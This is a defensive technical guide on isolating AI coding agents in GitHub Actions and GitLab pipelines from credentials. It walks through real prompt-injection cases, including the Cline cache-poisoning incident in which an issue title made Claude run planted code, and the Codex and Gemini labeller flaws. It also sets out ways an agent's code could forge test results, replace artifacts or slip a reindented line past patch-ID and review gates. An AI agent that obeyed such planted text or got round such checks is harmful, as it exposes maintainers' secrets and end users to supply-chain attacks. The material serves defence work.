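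In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard checkout step, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code under `pull_request_target`, or in a `workflow_run` that follows a pull request. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for July, but projects that pin the step to an exact version don't get it until they upgrade. Pinning is otherwise good security practice, so some careful projects may have gone longer without the protection. The change doesn't cover code that a shell command downloads or workflows that an issue comment triggers. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can restore it with an option that GitHub named `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to make it easy to spot in review.

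The same month, GitHub (2026) previewed rules that let administrators choose which people, programs and events may start workflows. Until then, anyone who could write to a repository could also start its workflows. An administrator can now let an agent push code without letting it start a workflow. From 2 December 2026, GitHub plans to use these rules to block the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless a policy allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories will keep the old behaviour.

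GitInject's theft of Google's model key needed this trigger, so the new default should stop it in any public project that hasn't opted out. The default will do much less to prevent the exposures that Wang and colleagues found, because most of them begin with an issue. Workflows triggered by a new issue can still hold secrets, and maintainers can keep those secrets from the agent only by how they divide the jobs.

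When a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, comes from a fork, its pipeline normally runs in the fork, where the original project's secrets don't exist. A member of the original project can run the pipeline there instead, with that project's secrets, but should read the change first. Maintainers can also mark a secret as protected, which limits it to protected branches and tags. GitLab (2026) announced a secrets manager in October that can restrict a secret to a single job. For scheduled agent runs, DQ Channels' *GitLab agentic automations* reports that GitLab uses a dedicated service account with its own limited permissions.

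### How the separation breaks by accident

Untrusted code can reach a credential even in a workflow that looks properly divided, often because of the checkout step. This step uses the repository token to copy a private project, and by default it saves the token so that later steps can use Git without logging in again. Older versions save it in the copied repository's Git settings. Newer versions save it in a temporary file outside the repository, but other programs in the job can still read that file. An agent or a test can therefore find a token that nobody meant to give it.

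Setting `persist-credentials` to `false` stops the checkout step from keeping a copy of the token. The `permissions` line matters more, because code that gains administrator rights on the runner may still be able to read the token from the runner software's memory. Making the token read-only leaves it of little use to an attacker, however it is stolen.

The publishing job can also run the agent's code without an obvious build step. For example, the job might apply the agent's patch and then install a tool for formatting release notes. If the patch changed the list of dependencies, the installation can run a package the agent chose. Local actions, which are reusable steps that a workflow loads from a folder in the repository, carry the same risk. If the patch changes that folder, the step runs the agent's code with write access, even though the workflow file looks the same.

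auto-pr avoids part of this problem by downloading its artifact to a temporary folder, where it can't overwrite the trusted files. It also reads the files in the artifact only as data. The same project has switched off CodeQL's checks for untrusted checkouts, because the scanner doesn't fully follow permissions across workflows and can raise false alarms about the design. The drawback is that those checks won't warn the maintainers if a later edit introduces the real flaw.

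Self-hosted runners can break the separation between jobs even when the workflow file is correct. GitHub's own runners usually give each job a separate machine, but a company may keep one machine running for months and send it every job. A test could leave a program running on that machine or replace a tool that the next privileged job uses. GitHub tells projects that use `pull_request_target` to make sure that self-hosted runners can't reach internal systems and aren't reused for later runs. Runs can also affect each other through shared storage. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that closed one such route by giving runs that outsiders can start read-only access to the default branch's cache.

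Cloud credentials are harder to spot when reviewing a workflow file, because many projects no longer store them as secrets. Instead, a job with the permission `id-token: write` requests a signed token from GitHub that identifies the job's repository and branch. The cloud provider checks the token against a rule the project has written and issues a temporary credential if it matches. If the rule accepts any run from the repository, an untrusted job with that permission can get the same credential as the release job. It is safer to give the permission only to the job that needs it and to write a rule that accepts only the release environment.

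### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source project from GitHub that runs agents inside GitHub Actions, is the most fully documented ready-made version of the separation. It reached general release on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The maintainer describes a task in plain English in a Markdown file, under a header that sets the trigger, the permissions and the kinds of output the agent may produce. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary workflow with separate jobs.

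The agent runs in a container, which isolates it from the other programs on the runner. It needs compilers and other tools, but installing a second set inside the container would duplicate setup work and require the firewall to allow more destinations. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's whole file system, with empty folders laid over selected locations to hide their contents. The agent can use the installed tools, but it could also read anything sensitive in a folder that GitHub forgot to cover.

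By default, a firewall blocks the agent's outgoing traffic except to domains on an allowed list. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes enforcement on the host machine, in the container and in a web proxy. If the proxy crashes, the host's rules still block the traffic. An attacker with full control of the host could remove those rules, but GitHub places that case outside its threat model.

Anthropic recommends network controls because they can block a transfer of stolen data even after a malicious file has misled the agent. They are less useful when stolen data can leave through an allowed destination, as it did through the repository in Guan's attack on Copilot.

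A separate proxy holds the model key. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the model provider. This prevents theft of the key, but a manipulated agent could still misuse the model and run up the bill. A gateway keeps the credentials for the agent's other tools in another container.

The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It describes the operation it wants, and a program records the request in a file. After the agent's job finishes, another job with write access reads the file. This job checks each request against the maintainer's limits and removes secrets and disallowed links from the text before carrying out the request. A maintainer might, for example, allow comments and at most three pull requests per run.

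GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, turns this design into requirements. The agent's job must not have any GitHub write permission. Its requests may reach the privileged job only as stored artifacts, never through environment variables, network connections or shared folders. Each privileged job must request as few permissions as possible, and the agent must not be able to reach that job's credentials.

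A program can check for write permissions by reading the compiled workflow. The requirement that no credential reaches the agent is harder to verify, because one could leak through a log, an error message or a generated settings file. The specification relies on a manual audit to check this requirement.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that runs before any writes and looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches. GitHub calls this step AI-powered, so text that misled the agent might also mislead the detector. If so, the agent's job would still have no write access, but the privileged job might carry out a harmful request that fell within the maintainer's limits. The specification accepts a similar risk, that an agent can produce content that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation.

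The product also restricts what the agent reads. In public repositories, GitHub by default hides content from the agent unless it was written by an owner, member or collaborator. This would block most of the attacks that start with a stranger's issue. But workflows that sort strangers' issues have to turn the filter off, and they are among the most exposed. *Security Best Practices*, an older guide from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a similar restriction on pull requests from forks, which don't start an agentic workflow unless the maintainer allows it.

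Maintainers can undo much of this. When GitHub (2026) opened the public preview in June, it described the agent's read-only permissions as a default, which a workflow's author can change. The author can also pass credentials to the agent's tools or add custom jobs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A reviewer therefore has to read the compiled workflow to know whether a particular agent is separated from its credentials.

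### Starting CI on an agent's pull request

The three-job workflow ends by opening a pull request, but the project's usual checks may not have run on it. Under a long-standing GitHub rule, most events that a workflow causes with its repository token don't start another workflow. Without this rule, a workflow that opens a pull request whenever one arrives could keep triggering itself. The `test` job has already run the test suite, but if the project requires its usual checks before a merge, the pull request can't be merged until they run.

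Maintainers often get around the rule by opening the pull request with a different credential, such as a personal token or the key of a GitHub App, so that the checks start automatically. The publishing job then holds a stronger and usually longer-lived credential, which makes it more important that the job runs nothing from the change. The checks may also run with the project's secrets, because the agent's branch belongs to the original repository.

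Checks on Copilot's pull requests wait for a person's approval unless an administrator has removed that requirement. The person can look for changed workflow files, new dependencies or odd test code before any of it runs. An ordinary pull request from a fork has access to little worth stealing, and GitHub says approval there is meant to prevent abuse of its computers. Approval is more valuable for an agent's branch in the original repository, where approving a run may give its code access to credentials.

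Approval takes time, and an agent can produce changes faster than anybody can read them. The approver also has to judge whether the code is safe to run, separately from whether it is good enough to merge. Someone who clears twenty harmless runs a day will probably start approving them without looking. The safe-outputs specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. GitLab now sells agent flows that carry a change through review, tests and approvals without waiting between stages.

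A project can save its reviewers' attention by requiring approval only before the jobs that write. GitHub describes a gate between these jobs and the agent's job. The run pauses there until a designated reviewer approves, and the agent can't influence the pause because GitHub's system enforces it. The reviewer sees output that has already passed the automated scan. This is better than requiring approval for every run if the earlier jobs hold no credentials, because bad code in those jobs can do little more than waste computing time.

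GitHub also now holds runs that it considers suspicious, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* reports that this applies to public repositories and that someone with write access has to approve a held run from an authenticated session. GitHub hasn't published its criteria or the number of false alarms, so maintainers can't tell how often a dangerous run gets through.

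### After the merge

The separation protects credentials only until somebody merges the change. After that, the agent's code is part of the main branch, and workflows that start from that branch may run it with release credentials. If the change edited a workflow file, the edited version is now trusted too.

Maintainers can divide the release in the same way, with one job that builds the package without credentials and another that uploads the finished file. This keeps the registry key away from the merged code. It doesn't help with tests that have to log in to a paid service, because those tests need the code and the credential in the same job. It also doesn't stop malicious code from being published. If a reviewer misses some in the date library, the upload job will publish it without running it, and the code will first run with access to valuable credentials on the computers of the people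 who install it.

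## What may pass from the untrusted job to the privileged job

The privileged `publish` job needs data from the `propose` job, even when they run on separate machines. An attacker who controls `propose` also controls what it sends. Separating the jobs therefore protects `publish` only if `publish` treats everything it receives as untrusted input, even from a job in the same workflow file.

Maintainers can easily forget that data from the untrusted job is also untrusted, because it arrives through their own pipeline. Someone who would never run a script from a stranger's email may let a release job unpack a folder that an untrusted test run filled.

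### Job outputs

A job output is a short text value that one job sets and a later job reads. Wang and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a model writes that text. In the pattern they call prompt-to-script, a stranger's text enters a model's prompt, the model's answer becomes an output, and a later script acts on it. The script runs exactly as the maintainers wrote it, but on a value the stranger influenced without supplying any code.

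The main example is the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, which has two jobs. When somebody opens an issue, the `get-labels` job puts the title and body into a prompt and asks Codex to return suitable labels as JSON. Codex's final message becomes the job's output. The `apply-labels` job then adds each label in that output to the issue. A stranger can still influence the result despite the split, because the second job applies whatever labels the first one returns.

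A wrong label can be a security problem because some projects use labels as permissions. For example, a workflow might start only on issues with a label that maintainers apply after reading them. If the labeller can apply any label in the repository, a stranger may be able to get that label.

The damage is worse when the script treats the answer as part of a command. GitHub's template for summarising new issues inserted the model's summary into a shell command before the shell parsed it. A summary with the right punctuation could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run the rest as a command with access to a token that could write to issues. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary through an environment variable. Projects that had already copied the template didn't get the correction, and 93 of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used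 the old version.

In Google's example workflow for sorting issues in batches, Gemini returned an issue number and a set of labels for each issue, and a later job applied the labels. The workflow checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to an issue in the batch. An attacker could therefore use a planted issue to change the labels on another issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found that more than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. They reported the flaw to Google, which then fixed the example.

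A script has to check every field that affects what it does. The second job of a labeller could do so like this:

```yaml
  apply-labels:                    # PRIVILEGED: can edit issues
    needs: get-labels
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}     # from GitHub
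          ANSWER: ${{ needs.get-labels.outputs.labels }}  # from the model
        run: |
          jq -es '
            length == 1 and (.[0] |
              keys == ["labels"] and
              (.labels | type == "array" and length <= 3) and
              (.labels - ["bug", "documentation", "question"] == []))
          ' <<< "$ANSWER" > /dev/null
          jq -r '.labels[]' <<< "$ANSWER" |
            while read -r label; do
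              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$label"
            done
```

The first `jq` command accepts only a single JSON object with one field, `labels`, containing at most three entries from a fixed list. Any other input stops the step before it changes the issue. The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, so the model can't redirect the change to another issue.

The fixed list of labels matters more than the fixed structure, because an answer can have the right structure and still name a label that starts a deployment. With the list in place, a stranger can still get a crash report labelled as a question, but a maintainer can easily correct that.

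Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of AI actions offer outputs of this kind, such as validated sets of labels, instead of free text. This works only when maintainers can list the acceptable answers in advance, which they can't do for summaries or patches. A privileged job can shorten free text and remove links from it, but it can't check whether the text is true.

### Declared write requests

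GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same idea to most changes an agent might want to make on GitHub. The program on the agent's side checks each request against a schema, a fixed description of the required fields and their types, before recording the request in the file for the privileged job.

The schema check runs on the agent's side, so it mainly helps the agent correct malformed requests. An attacker who took over the whole job might bypass the check by writing to the file directly. The project's protection therefore depends on the checks in the privileged job, which cover the structure, type, count and target of requests.

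GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists default limits on requests per run for each type of operation. The limits are one each for new issues, comments and pull requests, five for adding labels and ten for closing pull requests. Code-scanning alerts have no limit.

The target is the issue or pull request that the operation will change. By default, this is the one that triggered the run, and the privileged job takes its number from GitHub's record of the event. A maintainer can set a different number in advance. The agent can choose a target only under a wildcard setting. GitHub's safe-outputs specification requires the job to abort if the target differs from the authorised one, a check that Google's batch example lacked. However, a workflow that sorts issues in batches needs the wildcard, so its maintainers still have to restrict which issues it may change.

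The specification requires equally strict checks on some values from trusted jobs. A workflow can open an issue through which people guide a running agent, and later use the same issue to report a failure. Before updating the issue, the final job must confirm that the issue number is a positive integer and refers to an open issue in the workflow's own repository. Otherwise, a garbled number could make the job overwrite an unrelated issue.

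For code changes, the request includes a patch. As of May 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* listed default limits of 100 files and 1,024 KB per patch, which maintainers can raise. The limits keep an agent from overwhelming reviewers with large patches. They offer little protection against malicious code, since a back door may need only one line. Separate rules restrict which files a patch may change.

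The agent can't choose the pull request's target branch unless the maintainer has listed alternatives, and it can't override the setting that makes the pull request a draft. The privileged job applies the patch to the latest version of the target branch, even if other people have changed that branch since the agent started. Any tests the agent ran may therefore have run on different code. If the patch conflicts with the newer changes, the job applies it to the commit the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

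Some of the available operations are so powerful that even a well-formed request can be unsafe. One approves a workflow run that is waiting for permission to start, and an experimental one merges a pull request. A maintainer who enables the first may let an agent give an approval that was meant to ensure a person looked at the code before it ran.

### Logs, test reports and shared workspaces

The `test` job produces a log, and many projects also save a test report. The agent's code can write anything to either one, so both can show that every test passed whether or not that is true. The job status that GitHub records is only slightly better evidence. It shows that the commands finished without reporting a failure, and the code under test may be able to make that happen even when a test fails.

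A privileged job that posts test results should therefore treat the report as data. It can extract the counts of passed and failed tests, check that they are numbers, and discard the rest. It shouldn't print the raw log, because GitHub's runner interprets some specially formatted lines of a job's output as commands. It also shouldn't give the log to an agent with write access, which is the mistake GitInject's log attack exploited.

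A workspace is the folder in which a job checks out and builds the project. Its files may not match the main branch, because an earlier step, or an earlier job on a reused self-hosted runner, may have changed a build script. The .git folder is also dangerous to inherit, because its settings can make ordinary Git commands start other programs. A file that nothing executes can still do harm if an agent reads it, as in the OpenAI workflow that Novee Security examined.

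Running the privileged job on a new machine with a new checkout solves this, unless the untrusted job uploads its entire workspace as an artifact and the privileged job unpacks the altered files. `propose` therefore uploads only a patch, which `publish` applies to its own copy of the project. A job that has to unpack several files should use a temporary folder, as auto-pr does, and check that every path it opens stays inside that folder.

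### Cache poisoning and the Cline incident

A cache stores files that are slow to produce, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later runs can reuse them. A workflow saves the files under a name, called a key, and another workflow can restore them with the same key. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) describes workflows that ran strangers' code with a read-only token and no secrets. Khan had treated these as false positives in his search for vulnerable projects, but the code they ran could plant files in the cache for a privileged job in another workflow to restore.

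This weakness was part of an incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude responded to new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The job's token could only read the code and write to issues, and the job had no publishing keys. But it ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

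An attacker could use an issue title to make Claude run code. That code couldn't overwrite cache entries, but it could fill the cache past its 10 GB limit so that GitHub deleted the existing entries. It could then save altered files under the cache keys the release workflow expected. That night, the release workflow would restore the files and run them with access to the publishing credentials.

The cache key did not prevent this. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the workflow derived the key from the operating system and a hash of the lock file, which lists the exact dependency versions. The lock file was public, so anyone could work out the key. The hash covered only the list of packages, so altered packages could be stored under the correct key.

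Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. The maintainers then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. They also tried to revoke the publishing keys, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the rest of the package matched the previous release apart from its version number.

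Khan warned in *Clinejection* that the flaw also exposed production releases of Cline's editor extension, which could have carried malware to millions of developers. The keys for nightly releases could also publish production releases because the extension marketplaces tie keys to a publisher, not to a single extension. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

Cline attributes the exposure to the cache route, but nobody has publicly identified who took the token or when. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. Snyk reports suspicious cache failures in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, which an attacker or another researcher could have caused.

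Cline has since removed caches from every workflow that holds publishing credentials, and Snyk recommends that other projects do the same. Releases take longer to build without caches, but removing them is the simplest protection because the privileged job no longer restores files that another job could have planted.

The read-only cache rule that GitHub introduced in June 2026 would have blocked the route through Cline's cache. But the rule depends only on who can start a run, so runs started on a schedule, by a push or by hand can still write to the cache, whatever they read.

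The date library's workflow is one of these, because a maintainer starts it by hand from the main branch. The agent and the code it proposes both run in jobs that can write to the main branch's cache. The `permissions` lines don't prevent this, since they limit the repository token and the cache uses a separate one. A nightly agent that reads strangers' issues has the same access. If the library's release workflow restores a cache, a stranger's issue could still reach that workflow through the cache.

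Maintainers may have trouble spotting a poisoned cache entry afterwards. The trackr.live article *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that it looks the same as a legitimate one in GitHub's list of caches. The article also warns that projects on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies host themselves, may not have the new restriction.

### Caches separated by integrity level

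Some agents need to keep information between runs. For example, an agent that sorts issues might record which ones it has handled. GitHub Agentic Workflows can store these notes in a cache. It also assigns each run an integrity level, which measures how far the project trusts what the agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines the levels for GitHub content as follows.

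| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| approved | content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | content from anonymous users and new users with no history |

The maintainer sets the minimum level of material that an agent may read. GitHub Next suggests `merged` for agents that review or rewrite code, and `unapproved` for agents that sort issues from the community. An agent may write only to places at or below its own level.

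Suppose the date library has an issue-sorting agent at `unapproved` and a code-review agent at `merged`. A stranger writes an issue that persuades the issue-sorting agent to save a note that the leap-year tests are unreliable and reviewers can ignore them. If both agents used the same cache, the code-review agent would read this note, even though its settings are meant to keep strangers' text away from it. The second rule prevents this by stopping the issue-sorting agent from writing where the code-review agent reads.

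The safe-outputs specification implements the separation by giving each level its own Git branch, and a run may write only to the branch for its level. The cache key also includes a short hash of the policy that determines what the agent may read. If a maintainer blocks a user or raises the minimum level, the key changes, so the agent doesn't read notes from runs under the looser policy.

The levels record who wrote or endorsed the text but don't guarantee that it is harmless. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write at the `approved` level, and in a private repository every comment has that level automatically. The separation also covers only the agents' memory. An ordinary dependency cache like Cline's has no integrity levels, so the advice to keep it out of release jobs still applies.

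### Artifacts and their digests

The safe-outputs specification requires jobs to pass requests as artifacts because GitHub's artifact storage offers access control, an audit log and evidence of tampering. GitHub's notes on version 4 of its upload step, copied by ecosyste.ms, describe an artifact as an immutable archive with its own ID. A job can delete an artifact and upload another under the same name, but the replacement gets a new ID.

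This exposes a weakness in the date library's workflow, where `publish` downloads the artifact by its name, `change`, after the `test` job has run the agent's code. If that code replaced the artifact after the tests, `publish` would push an untested patch. The download step can also fetch an artifact by ID, according to a mirror of its documentation at git.yigid.dev. Both later jobs should use the ID that `propose` received when it uploaded the patch, so that a replacement under the same name has no effect.

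GitHub (2025) also added a check that an artifact arrives unchanged. The upload step computes a SHA-256 digest, which is a hash of the artifact's contents, and the download step recomputes it and compares the two. A mismatch originally produced only a warning, but from version 8 the download step stops the run by default, according to GitHub's release notes. The date library's workflow uses version 4, which would continue after the warning, so its maintainers should upgrade.

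A matching digest shows that the file didn't change after the upload step processed it, which rules out damage or tampering in storage. But an attacker who controls `propose` could have written a malicious patch before that step. The upload step would compute that patch's digest, and the download step would confirm it. A checksum that the untrusted job writes into a file beside the patch is weaker still, because the attacker can choose both.

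A signed record of a build can identify the workflow that built a package, but it doesn't show that the files used were safe. Cline now publishes its npm package with an attestation that links each version to a commit and a workflow run. The unauthorised February release would have lacked a valid attestation, because somebody published it directly with a stolen token. But trackr.live describes a release that had a genuine attestation even though the named workflow had built it using files an attacker had planted in the cache.

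To confirm that a patch is the one a reviewer approved, the privileged job has to compute the patch's fingerprint itself. It can then compare that fingerprint with the one a trusted job recorded at approval, stored where the untrusted jobs couldn't change it.

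## Which hash identifies a code change

The hash has to cover everything in a change that could alter the program. If it covers less, an attacker can swap the approved change for another with the same hash. If it also covers details such as the commit time, it will stop matching when nothing important has changed, and maintainers will be tempted to switch the check off.

### What the hash has to guarantee

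A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single character gives an unrelated value.

Two different inputs with the same hash are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hash values, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. If an attacker wants to match a harmless file that somebody else wrote, finding a second file with the same hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts for an ideal hash of *n* bits. An attacker who writes both files can use any matching pair, and finding one takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

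An agent under a stranger's control writes the patch, so it could try to prepare a harmless version and a malicious one with the same hash. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, describes an attack in which the attacker offers the harmless file until people trust it, then substitutes the malicious one. A check on an agent's work therefore needs a hash function for which nobody can feasibly make such a pair. With SHA-256, finding one would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any existing computer. In practice, hashing the wrong input is a bigger risk.

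### Four candidates

Suppose the agent adds this function to `dates.py` in the date library:

```python
def is_valid(expires, today, log=None):
    if today > expires:
        if log:
            log("expired")
        return False
    return True
```

The maintainers test and approve the change. Before the privileged job publishes it, a gate (a fixed check that must pass first) compares its hash with the approved one. The gate could use any of these:

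```sh
sha256sum change.patch          # the bytes of the patch file
git patch-id < change.patch     # Git's own fingerprint for patches
git rev-parse 'HEAD^{tree}'     # all the files after the change
git rev-parse HEAD              # the commit
```

The last two are names that Git already uses. Git's design document for its move to SHA-256 explains that Git names each stored object by hashing its type, length and content. A tree object represents a folder and lists the name, mode and hash of each file and folder in it, so the hash of the top folder's tree covers the whole project. A file's mode records whether it is an ordinary file, an executable program or a symbolic link. A commit object contains the hashes of its tree and the commit before it, so its own hash also covers the project's history.

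| | SHA-256 of patch | `git patch-id` | Tree hash | Commit hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | changed lines and a few around them | the same lines, by default without whitespace | every tracked file | every tracked file |
| Base commit | only nearby lines and short hashes of the old files | only nearby lines | unchanged files, but not the commit itself | yes, through the parent commit |
| File modes | of changed files | if the patch changes them | all | all |
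| Author and message | only in an email-style patch | no | no | yes |
| What else changes it | diff settings, Git version | some diff settings | nothing | new date, signature or parent |

The next table shows whether each hash still matches when one thing differs from the approved change. The results are for a patch made with `git diff` and a gate that uses the default patch ID.

| Difference | SHA-256 of patch | `git patch-id` | Tree hash | Commit hash |
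|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commit message has new wording | matches | matches | matches | differs |
| Git prints more lines around the change | differs | differs | matches | matches |
| Somebody edited the README on the main branch first | matches | matches | differs | differs |
| The `return False` line has four more spaces before it | differs | matches | differs | differs |

A matching commit hash is the strongest evidence of the four, but many pipelines rewrite commits. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows replays the agent's commits through an interface that signs them, which gives them new hashes even if the files are unchanged. Squashing several commits into one before the merge also creates a new hash. A gate can rely on the commit hash only if the commit that was tested is the same one that reaches the main branch.

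### Why the default patch ID is unsafe

According to Git's manual, the main use of `git patch-id` is to find likely duplicate commits. It ignores line numbers and, by default, whitespace, so that a fix copied to another branch can match the original even if the surrounding file has grown or an editor has tidied the spacing. The manual describes two patches with the same ID as "almost guaranteed to be the same thing", which is reasonable when nobody is trying to fool the tool.

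In Python, however, indentation determines which lines belong to an `if`. An attacker could move one line of the approved function four spaces to the right:

```python
def is_valid(expires, today, log=None):
    if today > expires:
        if log:
            log("expired")
            return False
    return True
```

The approved function returns `False` for every date past its expiry. The altered one does so only if the caller has supplied a log function. Otherwise it skips the inner block and returns `True` on the last line. The two patches differ only in whitespace, which Git strips before computing the patch ID, so they have the same ID and the gate would let the altered function through.

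The `--stable` option doesn't help. It keeps the ID the same when the files in a patch are reordered, but according to the manual, "All whitespace within the patch is ignored and does not affect the ID." In 2022 Git contributor Zhang added a `--verbatim` option that keeps whitespace. The same work also fixed the stable IDs of binary files and of changes that consist only of a header, such as a new file mode, according to Git's *Merge branch 'jz/patch-id'*.

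Even `--verbatim` ignores line numbers. If two functions contain the same run of lines, a patch that adds a check to the first can have the same ID as one that adds it to the second. With `--stable` or `--verbatim`, Git also hashes each file's changes separately with SHA-1 and adds the hashes together. This is weaker than hashing the whole patch at once, because an attacker who controls many files can search for a combination with the right total. The patch ID is convenient for finding duplicates, but a gate shouldn't use any version of it.

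### Why one change can have several patches

The SHA-256 of the patch file catches the indentation trick, but it can also reject a legitimate change. Git stores snapshots and computes the difference between them on request, and it can often write the same difference in more than one way. If a change swaps two functions, one diff algorithm may show the first function moving down, while another shows the second moving up. A moved file appears as a short note of its old and new names if rename detection is on, and as one deleted file and one new file if it is off.

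Some differences between patches are trivial but still change the hash. Git normally puts `a/` and `b/` before the old and new file paths, but a setting can change or remove these prefixes. A machine that converts line endings to the Windows style alters the end of every line. Git also writes shortened hashes of each changed file into the patch, and their length depends on how many objects the clone contains, so a runner that fetched only the latest commit may produce a different patch from a developer's laptop with the full history. `git format-patch`, which GitHub Agentic Workflows uses to export the agent's commits, adds the author, date, message and Git's version number.

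Binary files are more dangerous because a patch may leave out their content. By default, `git diff` reports only that two binary files differ and gives their shortened hashes. In a small repository these are often seven hexadecimal digits long, or 28 bits. An attacker would need only about 20,000 attempts to find two files of their own whose hashes begin with the same seven digits. If a gate regenerated the diff each time and hashed that output, the attacker could then swap one file for the other without changing the gate's hash, even if the gate used SHA-256.

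The `--binary` option puts the files' content into the patch. Git compresses the content first, so two machines with different compression libraries may still produce different bytes for the same change.

### Storing one patch or comparing trees

Maintainers can avoid most of these mismatches by generating the patch only once. One job writes and stores the patch, and every later job hashes and applies that same file, the canonical patch. The diff settings don't matter as long as the file includes the content of binary files. The date library's workflow is already close to this, since `test` and `publish` both apply `change.patch`.

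However, the same patch can produce different results when applied more than once. `git apply` treats line numbers as a hint, so if the file has changed, it looks for the surrounding lines elsewhere. If those lines occur twice, Git may apply the patch in the wrong place. A setting can also make Git remove trailing spaces as it applies the patch. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a three-way merge to combine the patch with newer changes. The gate therefore needs the hashes of both the patch and the base commit, and it should refuse to apply the patch to any other base.

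The alternative is to compare the trees that result from applying the patch. In the date library's workflow, `test` and `publish` could both run these commands:

```sh
git apply --index "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
git write-tree
```

The first command applies the patch and stages the result, and the second prints the hash of the tree that a commit would contain. The `test` job has to run both commands before any of the agent's code, because that code could interfere with the result. If both jobs get the same hash, `publish` is about to commit the same tracked files that `test` began with, regardless of how the patch represents the change.

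A tree hash doesn't record which commit a change started from. This matters because a reviewer approves a difference, and the same tree can differ by one line from one base commit and by hundreds of lines from another. The hash also covers only the files Git tracks, so a downloaded package could affect the tests without changing the hash. Whenever somebody merges another change, the tree hash changes and the tests have to run again. This is inconvenient on a busy project, but necessary because nobody has tested that combination of changes.

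Jobs also have to compute the tree from the change as it will be applied, which may differ from what the agent had on its machine. GitHub lets maintainers exclude files such as lock files from the agent's patch. If the agent updated an excluded lock file and then ran the tests, they passed with dependencies that the pull request won't contain.

The safest approach is probably to record the base commit, the SHA-256 of the stored patch and the hash of the resulting tree. All three are quick to compute. The base commit shows where the change started, the patch hash identifies the file that passed between the jobs, and the tree hash shows whether applying the patch had the expected result.

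### What a reviewer may not see

Reviewers usually approve the changes a website displays, which may not include everything the privileged job will apply. GitHub collapses files it considers generated, and a line in `.gitattributes` can mark any file as generated. Another attribute makes Git treat source code as binary, so the diff shows only that the file differs. An agent shouldn't be able to edit `.gitattributes` without a separate check.

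Reviewers can also hide changes themselves with GitHub's option to hide whitespace, which is useful when somebody has reindented a long file. If the approved `is_valid` were already in the library and a pull request only changed the indentation of its `return False` line, a reviewer using that option would see no change.

A submodule is a pointer from one repository to a commit in another. Updating it may bring in thousands of lines of code, but the diff shows only the changed hash. A setting in the repository's `.gitmodules` file can hide even that hash from `git diff`.

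A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Git stores that path as the link's content, so in a diff the link looks much like a text file with one line. If a build script writes to the link, the data goes to that path, which may be outside the repository.

Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) describes a flaw in which Git checked an extremely long file path under one name and then wrote the file under a shorter one. An attacker could use this to replace a submodule's `.git` file with a symbolic link to malicious configuration, which could run code when somebody cloned the project with its submodules. Comparing the trees of two commits would probably not have revealed the attack, because the path changed when Git wrote the file to disk. Version 2.56.1 fixes the flaw, so runners need an up-to-date Git as well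 as a sound gate.

The same release fixed a size check for binary patches. Git had checked a patch's size only before decoding it, so a small patch could expand past the limit of roughly 1 GiB and crash the program. A project's own limit on patch size may have the same weakness if it applies only to the compressed content.

A reviewer can miss or misread some Unicode characters even when the whole file is on the screen. Some take up no space, and others reverse the direction of text for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In source code, the direction characters can make a line that will run look like part of a comment. GitHub warns about some of them, but other programs may not.

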